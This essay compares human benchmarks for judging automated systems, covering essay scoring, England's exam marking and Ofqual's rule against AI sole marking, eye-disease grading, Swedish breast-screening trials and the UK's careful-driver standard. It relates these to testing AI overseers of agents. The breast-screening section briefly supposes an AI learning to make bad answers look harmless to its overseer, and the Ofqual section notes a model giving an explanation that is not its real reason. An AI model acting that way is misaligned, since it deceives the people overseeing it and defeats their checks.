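The limit on average marks is looser than it looks. If software marked a whole exam 0.15 standard deviations too generously and the pass mark was the average, about 6 per cent of candidates would pass when they should have failed. Williamson, Xi and Breyer intended their thresholds mainly for software working alongside a human marker, and suggested that software marking alone might need to meet stricter ones.

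Casabianca and colleagues, who work for the American testing company ETS, examined a measure that compares the software with a response's "true score", meaning the average it would get from many markers. With $M$ for the software's mark and $T$ for the true score, the measure is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } (M-T)^2}{\text{variance of } T}$$

On one question that asked schoolchildren to describe a picture, two markers' scores had a correlation of 0.82. The software's estimated correlation with the true scores was 0.993, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 with a single marker. Perfect software could have reached only 0.91, because the marker was inconsistent. On the new measure, the software scored 0.986 out of 1.

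The two approaches can also conflict. On another question, the software had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and its average mark was almost exactly right, but it scored only 0.25 on the new measure. The true score is still an average of human opinions, so the new measure applies a consensus panel standard.

### Senior examiners and definitive marks

Exam boards in England hold their ordinary examiners to something close to the best human standard. Before marking begins, senior examiners select some answers and give each a "definitive" mark. The boards mix these answers into examiners' work without telling them which they are. They typically make up about 5 per cent of the answers an examiner marks. Examiners whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

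Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, used about 16 million of these comparisons from 2017 to estimate how often ordinary marking leads to the grade that the definitive marks would give. These are the averages for single exam papers in some subjects:

| Subject | Chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% |
| Chemistry | 86% |
| Biology | 79% |
| Psychology | 64% |
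| Geography | 60% |
| History | 51% |
| English literature | 51% |
| English language and literature | 45% |

Grades are more reliable for whole qualifications than for single papers, because errors on different papers partly cancel out. A candidate's chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 96 per cent for a mathematics qualification to 52 per cent for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, at least 95 per cent of candidates would get the definitive grade or one next to it.

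Examiners in England have on average 10 years' experience of examining and 20 of teaching, according to Ofqual, the exams regulator. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* treats every departure from the definitive grade as an error. Tes reports that Ofqual rejects that reading. Rhead and colleagues point out that an essay can deserve more than one mark, and the boards record only one. That is a fair defence of the examiners, but a student near a grade boundary can still get a different grade depending on who marks the paper.

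Definitive marks can also be wrong. One or more senior examiners set them, and the boards keep no formal record of who did so. Sometimes most examiners give a different mark.

The width of the grades also affects the figures. Suppose an examiner's total marks vary around the definitive ones with a standard deviation of 4, and candidates are spread evenly within each grade. If each grade covers 10 marks, the examiner will give the definitive grade about 68 per cent of the time. If each covers 20, the figure rises to about 84 per cent, although the marking is no better. A team that reports only how often an AI overseer reaches the right final decision has the same problem, because the result depends partly on how many cases are borderline.

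### Why England still requires a human marker

AI systems are not currently allowed to mark these exams alone, however accurate they are. Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, which require human judgement (Ofqual, 2024). It was also concerned that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* notes that the rules define an assessor as "a person", which excludes AI.

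Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", but promising for checking human markers and training new ones. Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but said in the announcement that "our regulatory approach remains the same" (in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

Ofqual argues partly that language models lack true understanding, but that argument gets harder to rely on as models improve. Its argument about appeals is stronger. Students can challenge a mark and ask for a review, and even a more accurate model might still give an explanation that isn't the real reason for its mark.

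The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* objects that human markers get tired and their standards drift too, so the test should be whether AI makes marking more accurate, consistent and fair. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, cites a project in which AI matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time and sent uncertain answers to people. It doesn't say what kind of answers these were, which matters because 91 per cent would be remarkable for essays but fairly poor for one-word answers.

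Joanna Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), lists four things an AI marker might aim to do: predict human marks, complement them, replicate them with their flaws, or improve on them. Agreement with human marks is evidence only that the AI can predict them. Claiming that it marks better than people requires other evidence, which is hard to find for essays. A student's later results, for example, are only a rough guide to whether one essay deserved a B.

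The paper also warns that students may start writing for the software, concentrating on what it can measure. This problem is worse for AI overseers, because a model in training gets far more attempts than a student does.

### Eye disease and the value of discussion

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed how much a model's score can depend on the way experts settle their disagreements. Their paper, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied a Google model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause loss of sight. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. By consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease.

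| Grader | Cases missed, out of 210 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three specialists | 25 | 10 |
| Majority vote of three general ophthalmologists | 34 | 31 |
| Model | 6 | 123 |

Voting as a group, the specialists missed 12 per cent of the cases they later agreed on, and each specialist alone missed 18 to 26 per cent. The model missed far fewer cases than either panel but raised many more false alarms, because the researchers had set it to be highly sensitive. Whether the model is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with an unnecessary referral.

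The model's apparent progress depended on the answer key. The researchers measured the chance that it would give a diseased photograph a higher risk score than a healthy one. An earlier version, given sharper images, scored 0.978 against the vote and 0.960 against the consensus, so it looked almost twice as close to perfect when judged by the vote. The final version scored 0.986 against both.

The difference was larger when the model had to detect even mild disease. Sharper images raised its score by only about one percentage point when measured against the vote, but by about three points, from 0.952 to 0.984, against the consensus. One likely reason is that the vote missed some of the tiniest signs of disease, as the ophthalmologists most often overlooked small bulges in blood vessels. A team using the vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worth using.

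Some of the changes may have come from the specialists agreeing on more precise boundaries between grades during their discussions. A photograph could then move up a grade without anyone noticing anything new in it. The specialists also said that they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in practice, so their consensus is a best human standard.

It also required fairly little extra grading. Krause and colleagues needed grades reached through discussion for only 3,737 photographs while developing the model. The 1.6 million photographs they trained it on had ordinary grades.

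### Breast screening and the cancers that appear later

Breast screening has a better check than expert discussion, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. In many European programmes two radiologists read every scan. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could replace one of them. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the scans of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back.

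The researchers then counted the cancers that each combination of readers would have found. Two radiologists would have found 250, one radiologist with AI 261, and AI alone 246. Doctors confirmed the cancers, so these counts don't rest on the readers' opinions, but they leave out any cancer that all three readers missed.

Another Swedish trial, MASAI, followed women for two years to look for those missed cancers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual two readers or to a system in which AI highlighted suspicious areas and assigned each scan to one reader or two. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, doctors had diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings for the AI group.

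Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers found between screenings. Some of the others would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. If the trial had counted only the cancers found at screening, all 76 would have looked like a benefit of AI.

In both trials, the benchmark was the pair of ordinary radiologists who would otherwise have done the work, and verified outcomes showed how each arrangement performed. A company could test an AI overseer in much the same way by randomly assigning work to the overseer or the company's current reviewers and counting the faults that emerge later. It would need to be more cautious about the result, because an AI, unlike a tumour, could learn to make bad answers look harmless to a particular overseer, and a bad answer that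 the overseer approves may never be discovered.

### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a benchmark that is neither the typical human nor the best one. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

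The wording is close to that of the existing law on careless driving, under which someone is careless if they drive worse than a competent and careful driver would be expected to. This standard doesn't depend on what most people do, so speeding is not careful even on a road where most drivers speed. Even learners have to meet the standard of a competent driver if someone sues them for negligence.

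In 2020, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles. A vehicle could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Their final report in 2022 left the choice to ministers, because how much risk to accept is a political question.

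The government chose the careful and competent driver as the standard. It considered the average too low because that would include people who are tired, distracted or drunk. The no-fault option is too strict because a single crash caused by the vehicle would violate it, even if a fleet of such vehicles crashed far less often than careful people do.

The average driver can be much less safe than a careful one. If the driver is drunk, tired or distracted on one journey in ten, and those journeys are ten times as likely to end in a crash, the average crash rate is 1.9 times the careful driver's. In that case, automated cars that only matched the average would nearly double the crashes on journeys they took over from careful drivers, but would cut crashes sharply if they replaced drunk drivers. The Act's requirement to improve road safety overall matters because the benefit of automated cars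 depends on which drivers they replace.

Anthropic aims to make its command reviewer at least as safe as the average user, which resembles the average-driver option. A careful and competent user would read each command, check what it might delete, and refuse when unsure. Such a user would presumably stop dangerous commands far more often than Anthropic's testers did. But courts have had decades of cases to work out what careful driving means, and nobody has done the same for reviewing an AI agent's work.

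Crashes are easier to count than an overseer's mistakes, but fatal crashes are rare. About five people die on Britain's roads for every billion miles driven. Even if automated vehicles caused no deaths, they would have to drive about 600 million miles before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that their death rate was no higher than that, so early decisions will have to rely on minor collisions, near misses and simulations.

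The Act gives no figure for careful and competent driving and leaves the detail to the safety principles. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on these principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

### What happened to the benchmarks

| Field | Human benchmark | Who chose it | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay scoring | A second ordinary marker, with a minimum score | Testing researchers | Weak |
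| School exams in England | Senior examiners for human markers; AI may not mark alone | Exam boards and Ofqual | Mostly further opinions |
| Eye disease | Specialists after discussion | The model's developers | Possible, but not part of the study |
| Breast screening | The usual two radiologists | Trial researchers | Confirmed cancers, including later ones |
| Driving | A careful and competent driver | Government and Parliament | Crashes |

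The people choosing the benchmark were not always independent. Google's researchers chose the answer key for their own model, although their choice made its earlier versions look worse. For driving, Parliament set the standard in public, which seems more appropriate when the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to use the product.

In essay scoring and eye disease screening, researchers adopted more demanding measures when the old ones could no longer distinguish good systems from very good ones. Ofqual's rule on AI marking has stayed the same since 2023, regardless of what the models can do. The British driving standard allows for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful human drivers, so ministers could require more as vehicles improve, but the standard does not rise automatically.

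Human benchmarks can also get worse. Joanna Williamson warns that examiners could lose expertise if AI takes over much of their marking. The boards choose senior examiners from people with long experience of marking, so they might have to keep some people marking ordinary scripts to ensure that someone is qualified to set the definitive marks.
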